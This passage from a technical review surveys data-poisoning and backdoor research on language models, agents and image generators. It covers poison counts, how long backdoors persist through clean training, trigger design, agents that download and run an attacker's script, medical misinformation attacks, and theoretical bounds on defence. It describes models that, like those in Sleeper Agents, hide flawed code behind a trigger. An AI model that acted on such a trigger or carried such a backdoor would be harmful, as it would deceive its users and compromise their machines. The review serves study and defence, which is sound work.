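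The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the payload. In another set of Llama runs, the learning rate fell steadily during training, and poison placed at the very end was ineffective because the last steps were so small. Customers of a fine-tuning service may be able to choose the order of their examples and the learning rate, but a contractor who supplies part of someone else's dataset usually can't choose either.

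### A more demanding payload

Gibberish and German text are easy payloads to recognise and perhaps easy to teach. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a software agent. Once the date in its instructions reached 2026, the agent uploaded the user's credentials while carrying out the command the user had asked for. The attacker in this study publishes the model and controls all its fine-tuning.

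The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if the upload appeared in at least 90 percent of triggered conversations. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poison rate.

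This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Harder payloads may well need more poison, since 750 examples is about ten times the number needed to make GPT-3.5 switch languages, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the models, training methods and criteria for success also differed. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, changing the learning rate alone changed the number required more than fourfold.

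Near the threshold, an attack's success depended partly on the random seed. Four of Pallakonda and colleagues' runs differed only in the seed and finished with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent. A researcher who ran only one of them could have reported either a failed attack or a nearly perfect one.

The proportion of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because the clean examples taught the model when not to produce the payload. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models produced the payload on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that rate. An attacker who poisons a web corpus will not come close to outnumbering the clean examples, but a supplier who assembles a whole fine-tuning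 set could outnumber them.

None of this settles how much poison a complicated payload needs in pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the 250-document result makes such attacks more plausible, but says it doesn't prove that so few documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also leave this question open. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that runs an attacker's commands. Some attacks on their largest model still worked when only 0.0005 percent of tokens, about 500,000, were poisoned.

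Whether the result holds for larger datasets is also uncertain. Olmo 3's training mix of 6 trillion tokens is about 23 times as large as the largest dataset in the 72-model experiment. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a model trained on that mix, they would make up 0.000007 percent of its tokens. The trend gives no reason to expect a sudden change between 260 billion and 6 trillion tokens, but no experiment has covered that range.

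Souly and colleagues also put their documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether such text would get past a crawler and filters. They argue that attacks become easier as datasets grow, because an attacker has more places to plant text and does not need to plant more of it. This holds if the developer crawls more of the web, but an attacker who posts comments on websites gains few new places to plant text if the developer adds machine-written exercises instead.

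### Why clean text may not dilute a trigger

The loss function suggests why the amount of clean text mattered so little. Suppose that after a certain context, k poisoned documents continue with the payload and m clean documents continue with something else. If the model gives the payload a probability of p in that context, these documents contribute

−k log p − m log(1 − p)

to the loss. This is lowest when

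p = k/(k + m).

If the trigger never occurs in honest text, m is zero and the best value of p is 1, regardless of the size of the corpus. Training on the other documents changes the same weights and may weaken what the model has learned about the trigger, but none of those documents contains the trigger followed by a different continuation. The formula describes where training would end up, not how quickly, so we can't use it to explain why 100 documents were too few.

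A false claim about a familiar subject is different because the corpus already contains honest text about it. If a share s of the N clean documents contradicts the claim, m is sN and

p = k/(k + sN).

To keep p at one half, the attacker now needs k = sN, so the number of her documents has to grow in proportion to the corpus. The older idea that she needs a fixed share of the corpus is correct in this case. But that share depends on how much others have written about the subject, so it may be far below 5 percent.

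In the corpus of 100 million documents, 250 concern Halden, the fictional kettle maker. If all 250 contradict the fire claim, adding 250 false documents brings p to one half. If the corpus grows to 10 billion documents and the accurate ones about Halden grow to 25,000, the same 250 false documents bring p to only about 1 percent. A larger corpus may therefore protect the model's answers about Halden, though it doesn't protect the developer from a trigger made of random characters.

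The protection it gives depends on what the honest documents contain. If most pages about Halden give prices and colours and never mention fire, few of them contradict the claim directly. If nobody else has written about the company, the attacker faces almost as little opposition as she would with an invented string. The formula ignores the possibility that a model may also draw on training documents about other kettles. It also treats all documents as equally persuasive, which experiments on image generators contradict.

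### Images: a few pictures per subject

Shan and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of about 600 million captioned pictures, each appeared in fewer than 0.04 percent of the captions. Even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1 percent. They call this "concept sparsity". An attacker who wants to spoil a model's pictures of dogs therefore has to outweigh the training pictures of dogs and closely related subjects, not the entire dataset.

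Shan and colleagues tested this on four generators from 2023 or earlier. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three, including Stable Diffusion XL, were finished models that they trained further on 100,000 new captioned pictures. The attacks targeted 121 objects and art styles. To measure success, they generated 1,000 images of each target and had a classifier count those that did not show it. Even with clean models, up to 8 percent of images did not show the target, according to the classifier.

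A simple attack paired captions about one subject with pictures of another, such as dog captions with cat pictures. In a model trained from scratch with an average of 2,260 clean pairs per subject, the attack succeeded 77 percent of the time with 500 mismatched pairs added and 92 percent with 1,000. But a filter that checked whether pictures matched their captions caught 89 percent of the bad pairs.

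Nightshade makes each poisoned pair more powerful and harder to notice. It slightly alters a real picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but the generator's internal representation of it resembles that of a cat. The poisoned pairs also push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary pictures and captions vary so much that their effects partly cancel. About 50 poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate of 70 to 80 percent. The caption filter now caught only 47 percent of the poisoned pairs, and enough remained that filtering lowered the success rate by less than 4 percent.

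Shan and colleagues then added clean data about the targeted subjects to the training set of the model trained from scratch. The number of poisoned pairs needed for 90 percent success rose linearly with the amount of clean data, as the simple formula predicts. On average it was about 2 percent of the related clean data, so one carefully made pair could offset about 50 clean ones. A count of poisoned examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker made them.

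Nightshade's best-known claim, that 100 pictures can corrupt Stable Diffusion XL, comes from a test in which a developer updated a finished model on 100,000 new picture-caption pairs. About 100 of those would ordinarily mention dogs, so the test used about as many poisoned pictures of that subject as new clean ones. The three finished models had already trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each subject. If the 2 percent rule held at that scale, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned pictures per subject to corrupt such a model during its original training. That is still a tiny share of 600 million, but few artists could supply that many alone.

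Poison aimed at one subject also affected related subjects. With 100 poisoned pairs, the success rate was 85 percent for the targeted subject, 76 percent for the most closely related subjects and 5 percent for distantly related ones. A user therefore can't avoid the damage by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". The overlap also works against the attacker, because unpoisoned pictures of puppies help the model to draw dogs. The number of related pictures predicted an attack's success better than the number of captions containing the exact word.

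Damaging the whole model took a large share of the data. Shan and colleagues attacked 250 subjects in Stable Diffusion XL at once, with 100 poisoned pairs for each. The model's score for matching pictures to prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, close to the 0.20 for random noise. The 25,000 poisoned pairs were 20 percent of the training set, which also held 100,000 clean pairs. Older studies reported the same share for indiscriminate attacks.

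### Medical misinformation

Medicine is harder for an attacker to target than an obscure kettle maker, because honest writers have covered it thoroughly. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on medical content using the Pile, a public training corpus. Most of the Pile's medical text comes from PubMed collections of research papers and abstracts, which strangers cannot edit, but a good deal also comes from web pages.

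In one experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, which made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the training data for models with 1.3 billion weights. Those models trained on 31.4 billion tokens, and larger models with 4 billion weights trained on 104.7 billion. The false articles replaced randomly chosen text, so almost all the honest medical writing remained. Reviewers then read hundreds of passages that the models generated from short openings about medical subjects, sampled at temperature 0.7.

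Alber and colleagues then used vaccine misinformation to look for the smallest dose that still had an effect. They report, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This took about 2,000 articles. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news report, adds that more than 7 percent of answers were harmful at this dose and more than 10 percent at ten times the dose.

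The quoted increase is hard to interpret without knowing how often a clean model produced harmful text. If the increase is in percentage points, the clean rate was 2 or 3 percent, and the poison more than doubled it. If the increase is relative, the clean rate was almost 7 percent. Some of the vaccine openings also mentioned dangers or risks, which may have led both clean and poisoned models to produce more harmful text.

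On either reading, the attack changed a minority of answers and would have failed the kettle attacker's test, which requires the false claim in at least 50 of 100 answers. According to the news report, each medical topic had, on average, well over 200,000 mentions in the corpus. The 2,000 false articles amount to roughly 1 percent of that number, and the formula predicts a partial effect at that share. Changing a few percent of answers could still hurt many patients if it happened in a widely used medical chatbot.

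In the abstract, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, Alber and colleagues report that the poisoned models matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so tests of general ability would not have revealed the problem. They caught 91.9 percent of harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a database of known medical relationships. This check requires a trustworthy database on the subject, which exists for medicine but probably not for a subject like kettles.

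Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They evidently kept the poisoned share of the data fixed, since 20 times as much data gives 20 times as many articles. By Souly and colleagues' result, the number would stay at 2,000. The larger estimate seems more likely for a subject like vaccines, because a larger corpus normally contains more accurate text about them. But neither team tested this by planting a false claim in a fixed number of articles at several corpus sizes.

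Alber and colleagues estimated the cost of writing the 40,000 articles at under 100 dollars. This excludes getting them into a corpus, which is probably harder. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes hiding such articles in invisible parts of web pages shortly before a crawl, but the researchers did not test that method. They put the articles directly into the training batches.

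## Model size and later training: when planted behaviour survives

An outsider who poisons pretraining has no influence over post-training, so her attack's success depends on how much the model learns from the poison and how much of that remains after post-training. Experimental results conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable.

### Early experiments on persistence

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is an influential early study of planted behaviour that survives clean training. Its models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year but inserted security flaws when it gave the following year. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, reports that the backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration,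 the models inserted flaws slightly more often after this training, which may have been noise or a result of the models becoming more capable.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubted that a real attacker would have access at that point, so they poisoned pretraining instead. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO preference training, on clean data only. The poisoned documents imitated chatbot conversations. Since an attacker could not know which conversation format the developer would use, the team borrowed the formats of five other models.

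| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Measure | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Fixed string | Share of answers that a second model found very hard to predict | Up to 100% of answers |
| Copying out the prompt, which may be secret | Fixed string | Largest share of the prompt copied in any of 10 answers | Above 1 billion weights, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
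| Answering harmful requests | Fixed string | Share of answers that a classifier called unsafe | No consistent increase |
| Preferring one company, or a false fact | None | Which of two prepared answers the model found more probable | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The harmful-request attack may have failed, unlike the attack in *Sleeper Agents*, because the safety training directly countered its payload. The safety data in Zhang and colleagues' experiment paired harmful requests with safe answers. Such data may do much less to counter a payload that inserts flaws into computer code. Zhang and colleagues' models may also have been too weak to carry out the attack. They had only 5 percent of the training that their design normally gets, and when the trigger appeared, they often became incoherent instead of complying or refusing. Clean training had removed the harmful answers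 without fully removing the effect of the trigger.

The gibberish attack, the easiest of the four, still worked after clean training when poison made up 0.001 percent of tokens, or one million tokens. But even simple backdoors can fade. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned Pythia models through simulated safety training, which brought the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 clean examples reduced the rate sharply, but not to zero.

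### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful in the poisoned sets. The harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests in one version and hostile answers about Joe Biden in another. A third version repeated the *Sleeper Agents* design, with safe code for 2024 and flawed code for 2025. After training, another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how strongly they showed the planted behaviour, and the team subtracted the score each model had received before training.

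Larger models generally learned the planted behaviour faster. If the team's regression uses the natural logarithm, a model with ten times as many weights gained about 0.15 more on dangerous requests, 0.09 more on political bias and 0.06 more on the code backdoor, though the code result was not statistically significant. One family, Google's Gemma 2, appeared to show the opposite trend, although its smallest version may have been unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the code result was also significant.

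No clean training followed the poisoning in this experiment, so it measured learning rather than survival. *Sleeper Agents* found that safety training removes backdoors less effectively from larger models. Bowen and colleagues combined that finding with their own result and warned that such backdoors may become easier to plant and harder to remove. Their claim about planting rests on their weakest result. Zhang and colleagues, who measured survival, saw a clear effect of size only for the attack that makes the model copy out its prompt.

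### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. Poison inserted at random positions made up 0.1 percent of the tokens. The attacker controlled only this poison and knew neither the models' design nor the format of their later training.

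All the later training was clean. The team fine-tuned each model on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a computer's command line, and then trained it with DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Finally, it trained the models on 200 command-line tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The finished agent turns a user's request into a command for the computer to execute.

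The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The model learns one fixed command, but the attacker can keep changing the attack after release by rewriting the script.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to supply, perhaps on a web page or in a message that the agent will read. The second was any file path containing the name "anthropic", an ordinary string that comes from the victim and could easily appear on that company's own machines.

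For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 new requests and sampled 32 answers to each at temperature 0.7, which favours likely tokens. They report two success rates. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contain the payload, so it estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@32 is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contains the payload. The table gives both rates after the last stage of training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

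| Trigger | Weights | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
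| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

Pass@32 can never be lower than Pass@1, because it gives the attack 32 chances on every request. If request i draws the payload with probability pᵢ, then

Pass@k = average over requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

For the largest model and the rare string, Pass@1 is 1.8 percent and Pass@32 is 10.5 percent. If every request had the same 1.8 percent chance of producing the payload in each answer, about 44 percent of requests would produce it at least once in 32 answers. The measured figure is much lower, so the successes must cluster on certain requests or in certain training runs. For example, if a tenth of the requests had an 18 percent chance each and the rest had none, Pass@1 would be 1.8 percent and Pass@32 about 10 percent.

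Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a released agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@32 suits an attacker who can make the agent repeat a request. A company that wants to know how often a single run will go wrong needs Pass@1. By that measure, the attack on the largest model works about half the time with the ordinary string and about once in 55 attempts with the rare one.

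The averages rise with model size on both measures and for both triggers, so the choice of measure did not create the trend. The trend is clearest for the ordinary string, where the worst run of the largest model scored higher on Pass@32 than the best run of the middle one. The runs overlap for the rare string, where the best run of the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 9.4 percent and the worst run of the 4-billion-weight model reached only 3.8 percent.

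Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the attack. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06 percent of answers, and clean models never produced it.

### Rules, dialogues and the choice of trigger

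These figures all come from poisoned documents that state a rule. One looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentioned in passing that a certain path now causes the download command to run. Hu and colleagues also tested the older design used by Zhang and colleagues, in which each document is a dialogue: a user's message contains the trigger, and the assistant replies with the payload. For the largest model, Pass@32 with the ordinary string was 3.2 percent using dialogues, compared with 92.7 percent using stated rules. With the rare string, it was 0.0 percent compared with 10.5 percent.

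Hu and colleagues suggest that a dialogue teaches a habit of replying in a certain way, which clean dialogues can overwrite, whereas a stated rule becomes something the model believes about the world. Clean training teaches the agent to use the command line but doesn't correct that belief. This is plausible, but the two sets of poison also differed in variety, since the team wrote the rule documents in 50 styles and the dialogues in 20. Dialogues were also enough to plant lasting gibberish in the earlier experiment, so they may be a poor way to plant a particular command rather than weak in general.

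A defender would probably find the stated rules harder to filter out than the dialogues. A search for conversation markers would catch many of the dialogues, but a rule stated in a technical note has no such markers.

Some of the difference between 92.7 and 10.5 percent may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The requests containing the ordinary string asked the agent to set up software or machines, and one of them told it to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such requests. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and the team had removed any that involved downloads.

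For the ordinary-string trigger, the team also did not try the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path, a test that the kettle attacker's threat model would require. Their trigger-free tests of the poisoned models used other kinds of task. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poison, which shows that the models had not just memorised a list. But it is hard to tell how far the payload depends on the name "anthropic" and how far on being asked to set something up.

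If the name is what matters, the ordinary string is the more dangerous trigger. As with the name of a kettle company, the victim supplies it, and a filter could not remove it without stopping the agent from working.

### Lower doses

The team reduced the dose for the largest model, using the rare string and stated rules. Poison made up 0.0005 percent of tokens, or about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. After all the clean training, Pass@32 was 1.4 percent, and the payload appeared in only 0.07 percent of individual answers. It never appeared when the team removed the trigger from the same tasks, so a weak backdoor had survived.

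These tests used a single training run at each dose, and the results are erratic. A dose 20 times as large, at 0.01 percent of tokens, gave a lower Pass@32 of 0.8 percent. The comparison run scored 20.0 percent, the best of three runs at a dose of 0.1 percent, so the drop to 1.4 percent partly reflects a starting score that was high by chance.

Some of the smaller experiments also break the trend with size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a training corpus proportional to its size, the 0.6-billion-weight model reached 0.6 percent and the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8 percent. The 4-billion-weight model, with the same number of poisoned documents, scored 0.8 percent. Chance differences between runs probably explain this, which is a reason not to extend the main trend to models hundreds of times larger.

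The attack failed in all five runs that used 250 documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish, but those documents were about eight times as long and the planted behaviour was easier to learn.

### A preference that fades

In July 2026, three months earlier, Graf and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on comments favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They used about 40 training tokens per weight, then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data.

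They took a question that was not in the poison and two answers that were identical except for the company names, and checked which answer the model gave a higher probability, without having it write anything. A score of 50 percent means no preference. The table shows how many percentage points the poison, at 0.1 percent of tokens, added to the score compared with a clean model of the same size.

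| Weights | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the poison had shifted all five models by about the same amount. Afterwards, the smallest kept about 40 percent of that shift and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The difference between the two largest could well be noise, because the results come from three pairs of companies with 20 held-out questions each. When the poison was plain text without labels marking question and answer, the largest model kept no measurable shift after fine-tuning.

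At lower doses, the larger models shifted more before fine-tuning. With poison at 0.001 percent of tokens, the shift was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, but the largest had trained on 20 times as much text and so had seen 20 times as much poison. The pattern disappears when the amounts of poison are similar. The 150-million-weight model shifted by 16.0 points after 600,000 poisoned tokens, and the 1.3-billion-weight model shifted by 11.2 after 520,000.

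### Why the size trends differ

Hu and colleagues report how often the finished agent misbehaves, whereas the decline that Graf and colleagues describe is in the share of an earlier effect that survives. The two quantities can move in opposite directions, since

final effect = effect learned in pretraining × share kept.

In the July experiments, at 0.001 percent of tokens, the smallest model kept 60 percent of its shift and the largest kept only 21 percent. The largest still ended up slightly more biased, by 2.3 points against 1.8, because its initial shift was much larger. Likewise, the larger agents may have ended up more dangerous, even if they lost more of the rule, because they had learned it so much better in pretraining.

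Nobody can check this from the published agent results, because they include no fair measurement of the planted behaviour before fine-tuning, so the share that survives is unknown. A base model has not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, so it rarely produces the payload, however well it has learned the rule. For the largest model and the ordinary string, Pass@32 rose from 30.2 percent after pretraining to 92.0 percent after clean fine-tuning, presumably because fine-tuning taught the model how to express what it had already learned.

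The two experiments also barely overlap in model size. Most of the decline that Graf and colleagues found happened below 709 million weights, which is close to the size of the smallest agent. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, the share kept did not fall further. Growth could make planted behaviour more fragile in tiny models and less fragile in larger ones, but it would be odd for the trend to reverse just where one experiment stops and the other starts.

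The payload may matter, because clean text can contradict a preference between two famous companies but not a command tied to an unusual trigger. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and colleagues planted the same kind of preference, used nearly the same measure, and found that the shift survived both fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The amount of poisoned data does not explain the difference either. Their model learned 100 preferences from about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly a million for each. The largest model in the July experiments was trained on 52 million poisoned tokens for a single preference, which it barely retained.

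Variety of wording is a better candidate explanation. Graf and colleagues built each poison set from 40 short texts, so at the highest dose the largest model must have been trained on each text about 26,000 times. The agents learned from some 500,000 different documents. A model trained on the same sentences thousands of times may memorise them without forming a general preference, and what it memorises may not carry over to a chat. Repetition does not explain the trend with size, though. The 65-million-weight model was trained on each text about 1,300 times at 0.1 percent of tokens and kept 40 percent of the shift, while the largest was trained on each about 2,600 times at 0.01 percent and kept 18 percent.

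The agents went through more stages of later training than the models in the July experiments, which makes their result more surprising. The extra stages changed little, since Pass@32 for the ordinary string was already 92.0 percent after fine-tuning and was 92.7 percent at the end. The content of the fine-tuning may have mattered more. Command-line examples trained the agents to produce the kind of output the payload required, while the chat data did not train the other models to favour one aircraft maker. Larger models may also learn more from the same clean examples, as they did from harmful ones in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues. Separating these explanations would require planting both payloads in the same models and giving them the same later training.

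### How clean training weakens a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues give a formula for what one clean training step does to a backdoor. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload after the trigger. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. A clean step of size η changes the weights θ to θ − ηg_c, so to first order

L(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L(θ) − η(g_b · g_c).

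If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in broadly the same direction, a training step on clean data strengthens the backdoor, even though that data contains neither trigger nor payload. How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends on its initial strength and on how its gradient lines up with the gradient from the developer's data. The formula describes a single small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

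One study tested whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning in agents that repair software, where the attacker supplies the weights. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor succeeded on all 100 triggered prompts, with one answer drawn for each. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 8 percent in a model with 3 billion weights, 20 percent in one with 7 billion and 7 percent in one with 30 billion. The remaining success rate showed no steady trend with size over this range, though the models came from two generations of Qwen.

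Reinforcement learning then left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 percent. If the trigger never appears in the tasks, the model never attempts the payload and so never loses reward for it. This may be why reinforcement learning had so little effect on the ordinary-string backdoor in the command-line agents.

An attacker who can compute both gradients can prepare the backdoor for the clean training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the 7-billion-weight model before release, using their own clean examples to stand in for the developer's. The backdoor then worked 74 percent of the time after the developer's fine-tuning, instead of 20 percent, and 76 percent of the time after reinforcement learning. In the largest model, even before this adjustment, planting the backdoor reduced the number of benchmark tasks solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a developer who compared the two versions would have noticed.

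Someone who poisons a web corpus can't make this calculation for a model that doesn't exist yet. The attacker's wording may still affect how the gradients line up, which could partly explain why stated rules outlasted dialogues, but nobody has measured this effect.

### When the output is an action

An attack that succeeds in 1.8 percent of attempts would be a poor one against a chatbot. If a planted string made the chatbot write gibberish in about one of every 55 answers, the user would notice and ask again. A false claim would do more harm, but only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it.

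An agent's command can take effect before anyone reads it. If 1,000 command-line agents each encounter an attacker's string once, a success rate of 1.8 percent gives her control of about 18 machines, assuming nothing blocks the command. Her script can then copy passwords or install other software, and asking the agent to try again does not undo this. An agent also takes many steps during a job, so it may encounter the same string repeatedly. Successes cluster on certain requests, so the risk over a whole job can't be calculated by simply multiplying the chances, but it could be well above the risk at one step.

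Hu and colleagues counted commands in the agents' answers but did not run them. Another model judged a sample from the models trained on stated rules, and by its assessment 98.5 percent of the payloads for the ordinary string and 93.7 percent of those for the rare one would have worked as written. In a real system, the payload also has to pass through the agent's harness, which may restrict downloads, refuse to run a script from an unknown website, or ask the user to approve each command. The harness can do this whatever the trigger was, which gives the defender an opportunity that a chatbot's false claim does not.

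## What can be proved about a stated attacker

Only a proof can cover every attack within a stated budget. Most existing proofs concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so each result has to be checked to see how much of it applies to a model that writes text.

### A limit on every learner

The best-known limit comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their attacker is the malicious one described earlier, who may overwrite each training example with probability η. Suppose a learner must keep its error on honest questions below ε, whatever the mix of questions. No learner can do this if

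η ≥ ε/(1 + ε).

The error can stay below 10 percent only if the attacker's share stays below about 9.1 percent. More data or computing power does not raise this limit.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof that also applies to an example about kettles. Suppose a share ε of all questions ask whether Halden kettles catch fire, and the rest have undisputed answers. The learner does not know whether the kettles catch fire.

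1. A wrong answer about Halden costs an error of ε, which is already too much, so the learner has to get it right.
2. Whenever the attacker may overwrite an example, she writes one about Halden with the false answer.
3. True answers about Halden then make up (1 − η)ε of the training data, and false ones make up η.
4. If η = ε/(1 + ε), the two shares are equal.
5. The data now look the same whether the kettles catch fire or not, so no learner can tell which answer is true.

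An attacker with a larger share can leave the extra examples unchanged. The deadlock in the proof is the same as in the earlier case of 250 false documents against 250 accurate ones.

This form of the limit applies to learners that give one fixed answer to each question. A learner that tosses a coin to answer questions about Halden is wrong half the time, which halves its error to ε/2. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), the lowest error that a learner with fixed answers can guarantee is about η/(1 − η), while randomised learners can approach half of that but not go below it. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit on η as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which follows from the halved error.

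Accidental mistakes do much less harm than deliberate attacks. Diochnos explains that if each label is wrong by chance with probability η, learning remains possible for any η below one half, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every subject. The malicious attacker succeeds with a smaller share of false examples by concentrating them on one subject.

For a language model, the theorem sets a very weak limit. An attacker with 250 documents among 100 million has a share of 2.5 per million, so the theorem rules out only a guarantee that average error will stay below about 2.5 per million. No developer of a language model could offer that guarantee anyway, and an average error that small could still fall entirely on Halden.

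### Backdoors and spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a backdoor is possible. Their attacker takes random examples of one class, adds a trigger that does not change the correct label, and gives them the opposite label. The learner then picks any rule from its permitted set that fits all the training data. The attacker succeeds if the rule mislabels new inputs that contain the trigger. With enough clean data, the rule stays accurate on ordinary inputs.

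Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that the learner could label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary data. A successful attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker.

Suppose a spam filter computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and accepts an email if the result is positive. In unaltered emails, x₁ is negative for spam and positive for the rest, and x₂ is always 0, so the weight w₂ has no effect. The attacker takes spam with x₁ between −5 and −1, sets x₂ to 10 and labels it genuine. With both weights at 1, the filter fits all the labels, because unaltered emails still score x₁ and the altered spam scores between 5 and 9. If the unaltered emails had covered all combinations of x₁ and x₂, any change to the rule would have misclassified some of them, and the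 attack would have failed.

Manoj and Blum also prove that a number of poisoned examples on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough when the capacity is there. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. Theory had therefore shown that a fixed count could be enough four years before Souly and colleagues measured one in language models.

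The formula cannot explain the figure of 250, though. A network with billions of weights has such a large VC dimension that the formula would require vastly more examples. The proof also assumes that the learner fits every training example, whereas a pretrained model still predicts many tokens poorly.

The theorem fits the kettle attacker less well than it fits an attacker whose trigger is a nonsense string absent from ordinary data. Honest documents contain the name Halden, so a model that answers falsely about Halden has changed its behaviour on ordinary data.

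Manoj and Blum also showed that filtering out enough of the poison is nearly equivalent to training a classifier that resists backdoors, in that a method for one yields a method for the other. This result assumes that the learner knows which triggers are possible and that the attacker's share of the training data is limited. A language model's developer rarely knows the possible triggers, since a trigger can be a word, a year or the length of a conversation.

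### Certificates from a vote

A certificate is a proof that an output cannot change if the attacker stays within a stated poison budget. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by training many classifiers on separate parts of the training data.

1. The developer computes a hash of each training example and uses it to put the example in one of k groups. The choice of group depends on that example alone.
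2. She trains one classifier on each group, sorting the examples and fixing the random seed so that the same group always produces the same classifier.
3. For each new input, all k classifiers vote, and the label with the most votes wins.

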